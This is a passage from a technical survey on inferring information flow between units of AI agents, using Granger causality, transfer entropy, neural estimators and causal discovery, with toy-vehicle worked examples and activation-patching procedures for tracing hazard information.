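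Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that existing methods already avoided this by fitting only the full regression and deriving the restricted prediction from it mathematically. They tested one such method on an example from the critique, using 10,000 simulated series of 500 observations each. No estimate was negative, and bias and variance were both well below the lowest that separate fits had produced. The two approaches differed less for very long series, because both became accurate. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation, confirmed the strong bias of separate fits and obtained reliable estimates with better methods.

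Stokes and Purdon (*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, 2017) accepted the single-fit remedy and regretted having overlooked earlier papers on it. They added that many analysts still fit the two models separately. Anyone who computes conditional Granger causality between an agent's units should therefore check which method their software uses. Gutknecht and Barnett (*Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators*, 2019) supplied a significance test for the single-fit estimate.

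Stokes and Purdon did not withdraw their other objection, that Granger causality ignores how the receiver behaves. In the earlier linear example, Y_t = aY_{t−1} + bX_{t−1} + noise, if X takes a fresh random value at every step, the transfer entropy is 1 bit whether a is 0 or 0.99. Yet each input affects Y for only one step when a is 0, and leaves traces for hundreds of steps when a is 0.99. That difference matters a lot to someone looking for a unit that retains information about a hazard.

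Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, reply that the measure describes information flow, not the mechanism behind it. Stokes and Purdon doubt that investigators distinguish the two in practice. Both points are reasonable. Granger causality can show that information reaches Y, but a researcher needs another quantity, such as active storage, or an intervention to learn whether Y keeps it.

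Pelle and colleagues consider the bias problem solved but found other conditions that distort the estimates. When a simulated region received so much input that its activity saturated, Granger causality fell to zero even though the connection was still there. An LSTM gate that stays fully open or shut could hide an influence in the same way. *Granger causality revisited* adds that regression-based estimates can become unreliable when slow, unstable patterns dominate a system. This matters for hazard tracing because a unit that holds a hazard for a whole episode changes very slowly.

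### Bins and nearest neighbours

Transfer entropy does not assume linear relations, but computing it requires estimating probabilities, and most activations are continuous. The simplest solution is to sort the values into bins and count. With ten bins and one past value per unit, there are already 1,000 possible combinations of the target's next value, its past value and the source's past value. Using fewer bins requires less data but merges values that may mean different things.

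Binning works especially badly for units that change slowly. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* compares binned estimates with exact values for two linear units, one of which influences the other. Even with ten million time steps, the estimates were inaccurate when the target carried over nearly all of its value from one step to the next.

Nearest-neighbour estimators calculate entropies without bins, using the distance from each recorded point to its k-th closest neighbour, where k is a small number that the analyst chooses. A short distance means that similar values are common. The estimates become less accurate when each point consists of many numbers, because even the nearest neighbours are far away. For attention heads that output 128 numbers each, a calculation that uses the target head's current value and five past values of both the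 source and target heads involves 1,408 numbers per point. Reducing each head's output to one direction, such as a hazard probe, cuts this to 11 but may discard relevant information.

In *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour estimator on simulated systems with known causes. Rényi transfer entropy is a generalised transfer entropy that can give more weight to rare or to common events. Its estimates can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret, so they proposed three conditions for trusting a result. Rare events are of interest when the information concerns hazards, but they provide the fewest samples.

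### Influence that is not there

Small samples make unrelated units look related. In the toy vehicle, E has no connection to B and holds a coin toss unrelated to the hazard, so the true transfer entropy from E to B at step 2 is zero. An estimate from four episodes is positive unless the two bits happen to look perfectly independent in those episodes. The estimate can never be negative, so chance errors do not cancel out. It averages 0.24 bits over all possible samples of four episodes, and about 0.007 bits with 100 episodes.

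Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, measured this bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Two binary series of 100 steps, with histories of three steps, scored about 0.35 even after heavy shuffling had removed almost any relation between them. With 1,000 steps, the score fell to about 0.05. But when each series could take 25 values, unrelated series still scored between 0.20 and 0.25 even with 10,000 steps.

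The usual remedy is to compare the estimate with shuffled surrogates. The researcher randomly reassigns the source's recordings to other episodes, which breaks any real link to the target, and repeats the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the real one. The researcher should shuffle whole episodes, because shuffling single steps would also destroy the source's own continuity and make chance agreement between two slowly changing units seem rarer than it is.

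At step 2, B copies A perfectly. Suppose half the recorded episodes contain a hazard. With four episodes, A's values have six possible arrangements. Two of them give 1 bit, the original and the one with every value flipped, so the p-value is one third and even a perfect copy is not significant. With eight episodes, only two of the 70 arrangements give 1 bit, so the p-value is 0.029.

Kirkley proposes a corrected measure that needs no shuffling. It measures how much using the source shortens a full description of the target's values, including the table of counts the description relies on. In the eight episodes, B's value at step 2 can be 1 from zero to eight times, giving 9 possible counts, and four 1s can occur in 70 orders. Describing B's values without A therefore takes log₂(9 × 70) = 9.3 bits. With A known, there are two groups of four episodes with 5 possible counts each, and the counts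 fix the order, so the description takes log₂(5 × 5) = 4.6 bits. The saving is 0.58 bits per episode. If E instead is 1 in half the hazard episodes and half the others, a description that uses E takes 9.8 bits. The measure is then −0.06 bits per episode, which is negative because using E makes the description longer.

Testing many pairs creates false positives even if every test is sound. With 2,000 units there are 3,998,000 ordered pairs. If no unit influenced any other, tests at the 5% level would produce about 199,900 false edges. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an edge would count only if its p-value were below about 1 in 80 million.

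Strong links can meet this demand with little data. A perfect copy like B does so with 32 episodes, half of them with a hazard, but weaker links need more. Reaching a p-value that small takes about 80 million shuffles per pair, though exact formulas, where they exist, make shuffling unnecessary. Researchers can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false edges among those reported. At a rate of 5%, a map of 1,000 edges would contain about 50 false ones, which is tolerable if the researcher then tests the edges by patching.

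The choice of correction for multiple tests can greatly change the number of links found. Kirkley looked for influence between 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong, which form 306 ordered pairs. The uncorrected 5% test reported 93 links, while chance alone would produce about 15. Bonferroni correction left 32, and Kirkley's own measure was stricter still. In an artificial network, only pairs connected by the wiring need testing, which also reduces the number of tests.

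### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train networks to distinguish real data from altered data instead of counting combinations or measuring distances. They rely on a formula for the divergence between two distributions P and Q, a measure of how much they differ:

D(P‖Q) = max over f of {average of f under P − ln(average of e^f under Q)}.

Here f is a function that scores data points, P is the real data, and Q is the same data with the target's next value replaced by a random one. A network serves as f and learns to give real next values high scores and random ones low scores. One network takes only the target's past as input, and a second also takes the source. The information that the source adds is the second network's divergence minus the first's.

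In *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces*, Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) built DINE, which uses recurrent networks to estimate the directed information rate, the average directed information per step over a long recording. They tested it by estimating the capacity of communication channels with Gaussian noise, with and without memory. Capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, and theory supplies the correct value for many such channels.

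*TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) replaces the recurrent networks with transformers that take a fixed window of past values as input. In one test, the noise at each step depended partly on a disturbance 100 steps earlier. With a window of 130 steps, TREET's estimate of the channel's capacity was off by 5.0%, compared with 17.8% for DINE. With a window of 90 steps, too short to include the disturbance, TREET's error rose to 26.9%, while DINE's was 15.3%. A transformer may therefore be the better choice for a hazard the agent encountered many steps earlier, provided that the window reaches back that far.

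Luxembourg and colleagues also applied TREET to heart and breathing rates from a patient with sleep apnea. The estimated transfer from breathing to heart rate was larger than the reverse at every history length they tried, and it shrank as they included more of the past heart rate. This result fits what doctors know about apnea, but no exact value exists to check the estimates against. Neither team tested its estimator on the internal units of an agent.

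The main obstacle to using these estimators is that both assume stationarity, meaning that the statistical relations between the series do not change over time. The proofs for both methods also cover only the limit of infinite data, and *Directed Information* (2026) notes that DINE has no guarantees for finite samples. A poorly trained network usually underestimates the divergence. If this happens to the network that sees only the target, the estimate of the source's contribution is too large. If it happens to the other network, the estimate is too small or even negative.

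Both estimators also include the source's present value, which can create false links like the earlier one between A and D unless the researcher delays the source recordings by one step. They are also slow, because each pair needs its own training. At one minute per pair, testing every ordered pair of 2,000 units would take more than seven years on a single machine, so these methods suit a short list of candidates.

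In *TENDE*, Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025) argue that estimators based on the formula above can require exponentially large datasets. They instead use diffusion models, which learn a distribution by learning to remove noise from samples. Their method was more accurate on simulated data than the existing estimators they tried, and their preferred version of it cannot give negative values. The choice of units and encoding is just as important with a better network. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) reports that identical neural estimators performed very differently when given the same series in different encodings.

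### When influence changes during an episode

An agent that meets a hazard once is not stationary. In the toy vehicle, the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit at the transition from step 1 to step 2 and 0 at the other nine, including the one from the start to step 1. The mean is 0.1 bits. An analyst who assumes stationarity would pool all ten transitions and count them together. One episode with a hazard and one without give these counts:

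| A before | B before | B after | Without a hazard | With a hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

B is 0 before 12 of the 20 transitions. It stays 0 in 11 of them and becomes 1 in the other, which amounts to an uncertainty of 0.414 bits. Before the remaining eight transitions B is 1, and it always stays 1. Knowing A as well removes all uncertainty, so the pooled transfer entropy is

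T(A→B) = (12/20) × 0.414 = 0.248 bits.

The pooled estimate is about two and a half times the true mean, and more episodes would not change it. It is too high because the pooled calculation discards the step number. An observer who knows the step is unsure about B only at step 2, while one who doesn't is unsure whenever B is 0, and A resolves that extra uncertainty too. A longer history of B does not help, because in an episode without a hazard that history is all zeros at every step.

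Pooling can also create spurious links. E never influences A, and the transfer entropy between them is zero at every step, but the pooled value from E to A is 0.040 bits. This happens because the step number acts as a common cause. E is always 0 before the episode, so if E is 1, the first step must be over and A will no longer change.

One remedy is to run many episodes, line them up, and estimate each step separately across them. For A and B, this recovers the 1 bit at step 2 and the zeros elsewhere. Another is to pool the transitions but add the step number to what the observer already knows, which gives the correct mean of 0.1 bits but doesn't show when the transfer happened. Averages can hide a brief event almost completely because, as Tsur and colleagues note, the effect of passing events on the directed information rate decays to zero. A single one-bit transfer averages 0.1 bits per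 step over ten steps and 0.001 over 1,000.

Estimating each step separately requires more data. A thousand episodes of the vehicle provide 10,000 transitions for a pooled estimate but only 1,000 for each step, so the upward bias at each step is about ten times as large. Separate estimates also require ten times as many tests. With 2,000 units and ten steps, testing at the 5% level would produce about 2 million false edges if no influence existed. Pooling only neighbouring steps with the same relations reduces the data needed. For the vehicle, steps 3 to 10 can be pooled, but including step 2 brings back the error from mixing different relations.

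Episodes are harder to align for real agents than for the toy vehicle, which meets its hazard at step 1 every time. Suppose a robot comes across a spill at step 3 in one episode and at step 7 in another. Aligning these episodes by step number mixes the arrival of the information in one with unrelated processing in the other. The researcher can align them at the moment of the hazard instead, but episodes without a hazard have no such moment. After the hazard, the robot may also slow down or take another route, so later steps in episodes with and without a hazard differ in much more than what the robot remembers. Language agents are also hard to align because the number of tokens they write before each action varies.

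Starting every episode from the same saved state helps keep the early steps comparable. For later steps, the researcher can make every run follow the same recorded actions, although the agent might not have chosen those actions itself. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because an animal's responses vary from trial to trial. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* (Casile, Faghih and Brown, 2021) develops a version of Granger causality for neurons' firing that is meant to handle both changing input and differences between trials.

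### Recording too rarely

Even a stationary system can mislead someone who does not record every step. Consider a separate chain of three units, A to B to C. A tosses a fresh coin at every step, B copies A one step late, and C copies B one step late:

B_t = A_{t−1} and C_t = B_{t−1} = A_{t−2}.

A researcher who records only every second step has values from steps t, t−2, t−4 and so on. The toss that determines B_t happened at step t−1 and was not recorded, so A seems to carry no information about B. The value that C copied from B is missing for the same reason. But C_t equals A_{t−2}, which was recorded. The table gives the transfer entropies in bits. Each calculation uses only the previous recorded value of each unit and conditions on the third unit's value, because the value that C copies from B could also be worked out from a longer history of A.

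| Source and target | Connected? | Every step recorded | Every second step recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B to C | yes | 1 | 0 |
| A to C | no | 0 | 1 |

Both real links have vanished and a false direct link has appeared. Conditioning on B does not remove the false link, because the recorded values of B come from different coin tosses. Collecting more data does not help either. If the researcher records only every third step, all three transfer entropies are zero.

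Logging a language agent once per turn is an extreme case of slow sampling, because the agent computes at every token. One unit may pass hazard information to a second, and the second to a third, before the next reading. The first and third could then appear directly linked in the log, or all three could appear to change at once. An overseer who relied on the log might monitor the wrong connection and overlook the second unit.

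Which steps the researcher records can matter as much as how many. The toy vehicle's A keeps its value, so recording every other step can be enough. If the researcher records steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, A already holds the hazard bit at the first reading while B is still 0, and the transfer entropy at the second reading is the correct 1 bit. But with recordings at the start and the even steps, A and B both change between the first two readings, and the transfer entropy is zero throughout.

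Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, analysed how the interval between recordings affects Granger causality in signals that change continuously, such as those in the brain. Once the interval exceeded the time an influence took to arrive, Granger causality declined exponentially as the interval grew. But at some intervals, which they call "black spots", a real influence was nearly impossible to detect, and in some cases recording less often made detection easier. They recommend choosing the sampling rate based on what is known about the system's delays.

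Some of the lost structure can be recovered. *Likelihood-Free Overcomplete ICA and Applications in Causal Discovery* (2019) describes a 2015 result by Gong and colleagues. Slow recordings contain enough information to identify the influences at the original speed if the system is linear, its random inputs are not Gaussian, and each state depends only on the one before it. The shape of a non-Gaussian distribution preserves some information about how inputs combined between recordings that a Gaussian distribution would lose.

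Trained networks are rarely linear. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) reports that earlier methods for nonlinear systems could identify only a small part of the causal structure. The paper presents an algorithm that identifies the full structure without assuming a particular form for the relations, and tests it on simulated and real data.

These methods exist mainly because scientists often cannot record fast enough. A researcher studying an artificial network can, because the network computes in discrete steps and software can save its state at each step. The main constraint is storage. At two bytes per number, the 332,800 numbers per token that Sun and Kazakov recorded would take up about 333 megabytes for a 500-token turn. For most purposes, recording a few hundred units at every token is better than recording every unit once per turn.

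## Hidden common causes and duplicated information

Recording more often or collecting more samples does not remove a false link created by a common cause. In the toy vehicle, the transfer entropy at step 2 is 1 bit both from A to G and from D to B, although neither pair is connected. Both values are calculated from exact probabilities, so estimates from more data would only get closer to them.

The hazard observation explains both. It sets A and D at step 1, so they already hold the value that B and G will have at step 2. The observation is a confounder, a common cause that makes two units predict each other even though neither acts on the other.

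A confounder looks like directed influence from one unit to another only if it reaches the second unit later than the first. Units A and D receive the hazard at the same step, so the transfer entropy between them is always zero. Unit G receives it one step after A, which is the same delay that a real connection from A to G would produce.

### Common causes in a working agent

The toy vehicle sees its hazard once, which was enough to confound A and G. A robot that keeps a spill in view for 20 steps receives the information 20 times, and during those steps information will seem to flow between units that respond to the spill at different speeds. Analysing only the steps after the spill has left the view reduces this problem, but what the robot saw earlier can still confound the units.

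A language agent's software may insert the same safety rule into the prompt at every turn. Two attention heads that respond to the rule, one a few tokens after the other, will appear linked if the researcher pools recordings across tokens. Comparing episodes at the same token position avoids this if the prompt is identical in every episode, because a constant prompt cannot create a correlation.

The agent's own output is harder to deal with. Once an agent has written that an aisle is wet, those words are input to all its later processing, and units with no connection to each other may both respond to them. But the text can also carry real influence from one unit to another, if the earlier unit led the agent to write the words. Conditioning on the text removes both the confounding and this real influence.

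Position in the sequence is also a common cause, because many units change steadily with the token or step number. The step number alone produced the false transfer from E to A in the pooled recordings.

Finally, the common cause may be a component that nobody recorded. Neuroscientists call this the common input problem, and *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) proposes recording different small groups of neurons in turn until most of the network has been covered. This should work even better in an artificial network, because replaying an episode with the same inputs and random choices reproduces the same activity, apart from small rounding differences. A researcher can therefore record different units on each run and combine the results.

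Without such coverage, the true wiring may be impossible to recover. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* describes two small circuits that differ in crucial ways but produce nearly identical apparent interactions. Weak hidden inputs distort the results less. Chen and Yang (2026), in *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting*, simulated a circuit of five neurons and analysed only three. Their method still found the signs and relative strengths of the connections among the three when the hidden connections were about half as strong.

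### Recording every unit

One could reply that software can record every unit of an artificial network, so the analyst can condition on all of them and leave no common cause hidden. The table shows the effect of such conditioning in the toy vehicle. It lists transfer entropies to B at step 2, in bits, with different information added to what the observer already knows.

| Also known to the observer | A to B (connected) | D to B (not connected) | E to B (not connected) |
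|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The hazard bit H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All other units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding only F creates a new false link between E and B. E is a coin toss that never affects B, but anyone who knows F can use E to work out the hazard bit, and therefore B.

Conditioning on the hazard bit, the actual common cause, removes the false link from D. It also removes the real link from A, because A holds only the hazard bit. This difficulty is inherent in hazard tracing, since the variable that confounds the units is the information the researcher wants to follow.

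Conditioning on all the other units also fails, because A and D still make each other redundant. Even without D, units E and F would together make A redundant. At G, A already provides any information that E or F could add. Transfer entropy conditioned on the past of every other unit is zero for all 30 ordered pairs at every step, although the vehicle has three working connections.

No other calculation on these recordings can separate A from D, because a vehicle in which B copied D would produce identical recordings. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, makes the general point that different systems can generate the same probability distribution. Prediction therefore reveals causal structure only with further assumptions.

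In the toy vehicle, the wiring shows whether B gets its value from A or D, but in a trained layer B would probably be connected to both. Suppose that B is a weighted sum of A and D. Because A and D are always equal, weights of 1 and 0, of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 3 and −2 all give the same B in every episode. To distinguish them, the researcher would need to know B's value when A is 1 and D is 0, which never happens.

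In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) measure causal strength by comparing a system before and after corrupting a connection. If B received random bits in place of A's value, this measure would be 1 bit at every step from 2 to 10. But calculating it requires knowing how B responds to input combinations that do not occur naturally, and the paper notes that recordings cannot supply these responses even if the causal graph is known. In an artificial network, a researcher can observe them by feeding B the missing combination, which is an experiment on the network rather than an analysis of recordings.

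### Why duplicates are common

A trained network computes every activation from its inputs by fixed rules, apart from any deliberate randomness such as sampling the next token. If the recorded episodes differ in only a few respects, many units will depend on the same few facts. The vehicle's six units depend on two random bits, so some duplication was unavoidable.

Transformers can also duplicate information because each layer adds its output to the residual stream without erasing what is there. Information written at layer 10 may still be present at layer 20, and attention heads in between can read it and write it again, at the same token or at later ones.

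Evidence on how much of the stream is duplicated is indirect. In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) tested eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to see whether a layer helps predict the layer two steps deeper once the layer in between is known. Their index of this remaining dependence averaged between 0.002 and 0.025, which they considered negligible. However, the index measures the similarity of activations averaged over all the tokens in a passage, so it does not show that any particular fact, such as a hazard, has several copies.

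Researchers can also create duplicates, for example by including both an attention head's neurons and a probe reading calculated from them. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, analyse such a case, with a list of numbers, its average, and a third variable equal to that average plus noise. The list gives no further information about the third variable once the average is known, and the average gives none once the list is known. They prove that no causal graph can represent both facts in the usual way.

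Even an imperfect copy can hide the source of information. If D differed from A in one episode in ten, the transfer entropy from A to B conditioned on D would be 0.47 bits, and A would be clearly identifiable as the source. The transfer entropy would fall to 0.08 bits if they differed in one episode in 100, and to 0.011 bits if they differed in one in 1,000. At the lowest of these rates, a sample of 100 episodes would most likely contain no differences, and the estimate would then be exactly zero.

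An analysis can select a duplicate instead of the real source if the duplicate is recorded more accurately. Suppose the researcher converts A's activity to a single bit using a poor threshold, so that one recorded value in ten is wrong, while the recordings of D are perfect. The transfer entropy from A to B is then zero when conditioned on D, but the transfer entropy from D to B is 0.47 bits when conditioned on the faulty recording of A. The analysis therefore selects D, although no unit takes input from it.

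Determinism can also make a unit's own history a substitute for its source. Butler and colleagues give an example in which X influences Y but Y does not influence X:

X_t = 3.9 X_{t−1}(1 − X_{t−1}),

Y_t = 3.7 Y_{t−1}(1 − Y_{t−1} − 0.2 X_{t−1}).

Suppose Y was 0.5 and is now 0.74. The second equation implies that X was 0.5, and the first equation then gives X's present value, 0.975. Two successive values of Y are therefore enough to work out X. Butler and colleagues conclude that Granger causality would report a false influence from Y to X.

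Whether Y falsely appears to influence X depends on the model, however. A linear regression predicts X poorly from its own past, so Y may appear to help. A more flexible model can predict X perfectly from X's own past, which leaves nothing for Y to add and removes the false influence. But with a long enough history, it can also predict Y perfectly from Y's own past, since that past reveals X, so the analysis also misses X's real influence on Y.

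### Varying the inputs or adding noise

Different episodes can separate two units only if they contain something the units respond to differently. The hazard bit always sets A and D alike, so no choice of episodes will separate them. Apparent duplicates in a trained agent may not be exact. If one unit responds to spills and another to any slippery floor, they will match perfectly in a warehouse where spills are the only danger. Adding episodes with ice would separate them. A researcher who chooses episodes this way is already experimenting on the environment, though not on the network.

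Noise can separate units that have the same value on every input. Suppose the researcher flips A's value with a probability of 10% just after step 1, does the same independently for D, and lets each unit keep the result. A and D then disagree in 18% of episodes. Because B follows A, the transfer entropy from A to B conditioned on D is 0.68 bits, while the transfer entropy from D to B conditioned on A is zero. The drawback is that the vehicle brakes wrongly, or fails to brake, in one episode in ten.

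The noise has to be added inside the network, because adding it to the recordings afterwards would only reproduce the problem of the poor threshold. It must also be independent for each unit. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) describes the same requirement in experiments that stimulate neurons with light. The light usually reaches many neurons at once, and any of them may have caused the response. Patching one unit at a time separates A from D more directly.

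### Errors in strongly recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have tested how well they can infer wiring from activity when they record every cell. In a 2020 study, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete simulated a ring of neurons that all had the same pattern of connections to the others, with a single number scaling the strength of every connection. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they compared three strengths: weak, as in a circuit that passes on sensory input; medium, which amplifies the input; and strong, as in a circuit that serves as memory.

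With strong connections, the network produced its own activity patterns, and unconnected neurons became highly correlated. A wide range of inference methods then reported connections between these neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell. This is worrying for hazard tracing because the errors arose in the kind of circuit that retains information.

Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the errors to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the statistical model. To see how this can happen, suppose that a source's activity is positive as often as negative, and that its target responds to the square of that activity. Suppose also that an unconnected unit happens to track the square. A linear regression will then predict the target perfectly from the unconnected unit and give the source no weight.

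Chen and Yang's simulations support this explanation. They varied the strength of the connections in a three-neuron circuit and scored each method by the cosine between the inferred and true weights, which is 1 when the inferred weights are in the right proportions. As the connections became stronger, a standard regression model of neurons' firing became less accurate, because large positive and negative inputs cancelled and many combinations of weights fitted equally well. Their own method, which counts transitions between states of the whole circuit, stayed above 0.85. A version of Granger causality designed for firing neurons did about as well, but the ordinary linear version did poorly even with weak connections. A directed measure can therefore work with strong connections if its model suits the network.

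Small circuits are easier for Chen and Yang's method, though, because the number of transitions it has to count rises from about 10,000 for ten neurons to about 10^32 for 100. Chen and Yang therefore analysed the neurons of a 100-neuron network in pairs and in groups of three. Where both analyses gave a connection the same sign, that sign was correct for 91% of the inhibitory connections but only 36% of the excitatory ones.

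Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the network's activity and recording it shortly afterwards, before the usual correlations return. They suggest that simple correlations from such recordings could reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity. In a related approach, Chen and Yang sent brief pulses to the inhibitory neurons every 20 milliseconds, which helped their method find weak connections. For an agent, a researcher could damp the hidden state and record the next few steps. But if this reset both A and D, it would not separate them, because each would stay at 0.

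Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) report more encouraging results in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*. They simulated 1,000 neurons and recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours of simulated time. The reconstructed connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 and 0.99 for the network's two types of neuron. Their method uses timing to identify direct connections. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, while routes through other neurons produce slower peaks, so the fastest fluctuations mainly reflect direct connections.

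The method assumes that the network is in a steady state without strong collective patterns, and that each neuron receives independent noise. An agent that has just met a hazard is not in a steady state, and most trained networks have no such noise. Timing would not help with the toy vehicle either, because A's and D's values both precede B's by one step.

### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery methods try to recover the whole graph of influences instead of scoring one pair of variables at a time. Butler and colleagues describe the assumptions that many of these methods share, which trained agents meet to different degrees.

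| Assumption | Meaning | In a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal sufficiency | The recordings include every common cause of two recorded variables | Achievable, if they cover all the relevant units, inputs and stored text |
| Causal stationarity | The same causal rules apply at every step | Holds for a recurrent network with fixed weights, but not for fixed delays in a transformer |
| Faithfulness | Variables are independent only where the graph implies it | Often fails |

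Causal stationarity is less demanding than the stationarity that transfer entropy estimates usually need. A random walk satisfies it because each step follows the same rule, even though the spread of possible positions keeps growing. A recurrent agent also satisfies it if the analyst includes the input as a variable, because the agent applies the same update before and after a hazard. In a transformer, an attention head may read from five tokens back at one moment and 500 at the next, so a graph with fixed delays describes it poorly.

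Trained networks violate the faithfulness assumption more seriously than any other. This assumption lets a method infer a missing connection from an independence in the data. The toy vehicle violates it in two ways. B reads A but is independent of A once D is known, and G reads E but is independent of E.

A third kind of violation occurs when influences cancel (*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, 2025). *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a linear system in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂. If the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1, X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated. Exact cancellation would be unlikely with random weights, but near-cancellation is enough to hide a connection in a limited sample.

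Duplicated information can make the widely used PC algorithm delete real links. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever the two become independent given some of the others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) applies it to a chain in which X determines Y exactly and Y influences Z. The algorithm deletes the false link between X and Z, but also the real one between Y and Z.

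A search of this kind for B's sources in the toy vehicle would test A given D and D given A, and find B to be independent of the tested unit both times. If it runs both tests before deleting any links, B is left with no source. If it deletes links as it goes, the unit it tests second survives, so the test order determines whether it reports A or D.

Butler and colleagues list two methods that tolerate hidden common causes. The first, LPCMCI, belongs to the same family as the PC algorithm, which typically relies on faithfulness. The second, convergent cross mapping, is designed for deterministic systems and tests whether a target's history reveals the state of its source. It can't distinguish A from D as the source, because B's history reveals both of their states perfectly.

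## Patching internal states across time steps

Units A and D have identical recordings, so only a change inside the network can show which of them makes the vehicle brake. Patching makes such a change by overwriting a unit's value during a run. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) compares patching against recordings in small transformers whose important components the researchers had planted. When a confounder distorted activation sizes, the components with the largest activations had an overlap of 0.48 with the planted set, where 1 is a perfect match. The components picked by patching had an overlap of 0.80.

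### The steps of a patch

1. Prepare two episodes that differ only in the hazard. The starting position and any random choices should be the same in both.
2. Run the episode without the hazard and save the unit's value at the chosen step.
3. Run the episode with the hazard up to that step and replace the unit's value with the saved one.
4. Let the agent continue, so that it recomputes everything that depends on the new value.
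5. Compare the probability of the safe action with and without the patch.

For unit A at step 5, the saved value is 0. B is then 0 from step 6 onward and the vehicle does not brake, so the effect is

P(brake) − P(brake | do(A₅ = 0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Trained agents rarely change so completely, and researchers often report the effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched episodes. Suppose a robot brakes with probability 0.9 when there is a spill and 0.1 when there is none, and a patch lowers the probability of braking for a spill to 0.5. The patch has removed (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1), or half, of the spill's effect on braking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch may overshoot or push the network the other way.

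Some simple checks guard against mistakes in patching. Patching nothing should reproduce the original run exactly, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) verifies. A patch might also change the action merely by disrupting the network. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) includes one control to test whether any correct-looking activation would have the same effect, and another to test whether any change at all would. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) proves that patches from a clean run cannot rule this out without a comparison with random sources. For hazard tracing, a good control is to patch in a value from a different episode that also had a hazard. If the robot still fails to brake, the patch is probably disrupting the network rather than removing hazard information.

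### Patching the toy vehicle

The table shows what happens when the researcher flips one or two bits at a single step of the episode with H = 1 and E = 1.

| Unit flipped | Step | Braking at step 10 | Alarm G at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | changes | same |
| A | 10 | same | same |
| B | 5 | same | same |
| B | 10 | changes | same |
| D | any | same | same |
| E | 5 | same | changes |
| F | 5 | same | changes |
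| E and F | 5 | same | same |

Flipping B at step 5 has no lasting effect because B copies A again at step 6. Flipping B at step 10 prevents braking because the vehicle reads B directly and no later copy overwrites the flipped value. Flipping A at any step from 1 to 9 also prevents braking, but flipping it at step 10 is too late because B has already copied A's value from step 9. Repeating the patch at each step therefore shows when the decision stops depending on A.

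The transfer entropy from A to B was zero from step 3 onward, but patching A at step 5 shows that B still depends on A.

Flipping either E or F makes the alarm wrong from step 6 to the end, although E holds only the result of a coin toss. Flipping both leaves the alarm correct, because G only registers whether the two bits differ. A researcher who had patched them one at a time would probably not expect this.

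### Choosing the replacement value

The easiest replacement is zero, which needs no second episode. But half of all episodes have no hazard, and in those A is already 0, so zeroing it does nothing. Zeroing A therefore changes the braking decision in half of all episodes, while flipping A changes it in every episode. Zero can also be an abnormal value for a unit, such as one whose activity usually stays between 4 and 6.

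Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly replace a unit's value with its average over a dataset rather than with zero, and note that zeros may take the network outside its usual range. An average can also be abnormal, as with A, whose average is 0.5, a value it never takes. A value swapped in from another episode is at least one that the unit does take.

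Swapping also helps to distinguish units that carry the hazard from those that only gate its effect. The maintenance switch has the same setting in two episodes that differ only in the hazard, so swapping its value between them has no effect. Changing the setting, by contrast, stops the vehicle from braking, which could make the switch look like a carrier. Swapping F changes the alarm, but the test misses E because E also has the same value in both episodes. To find E, the researcher needs a second pair of episodes in which the coin toss differs.

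Replacing a whole hidden state avoids the need to choose a unit, but *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that it may transfer several properties at once, including how far a computation has progressed. If a robot's position differs between the two episodes, the patch will transfer information about both the position and the hazard.

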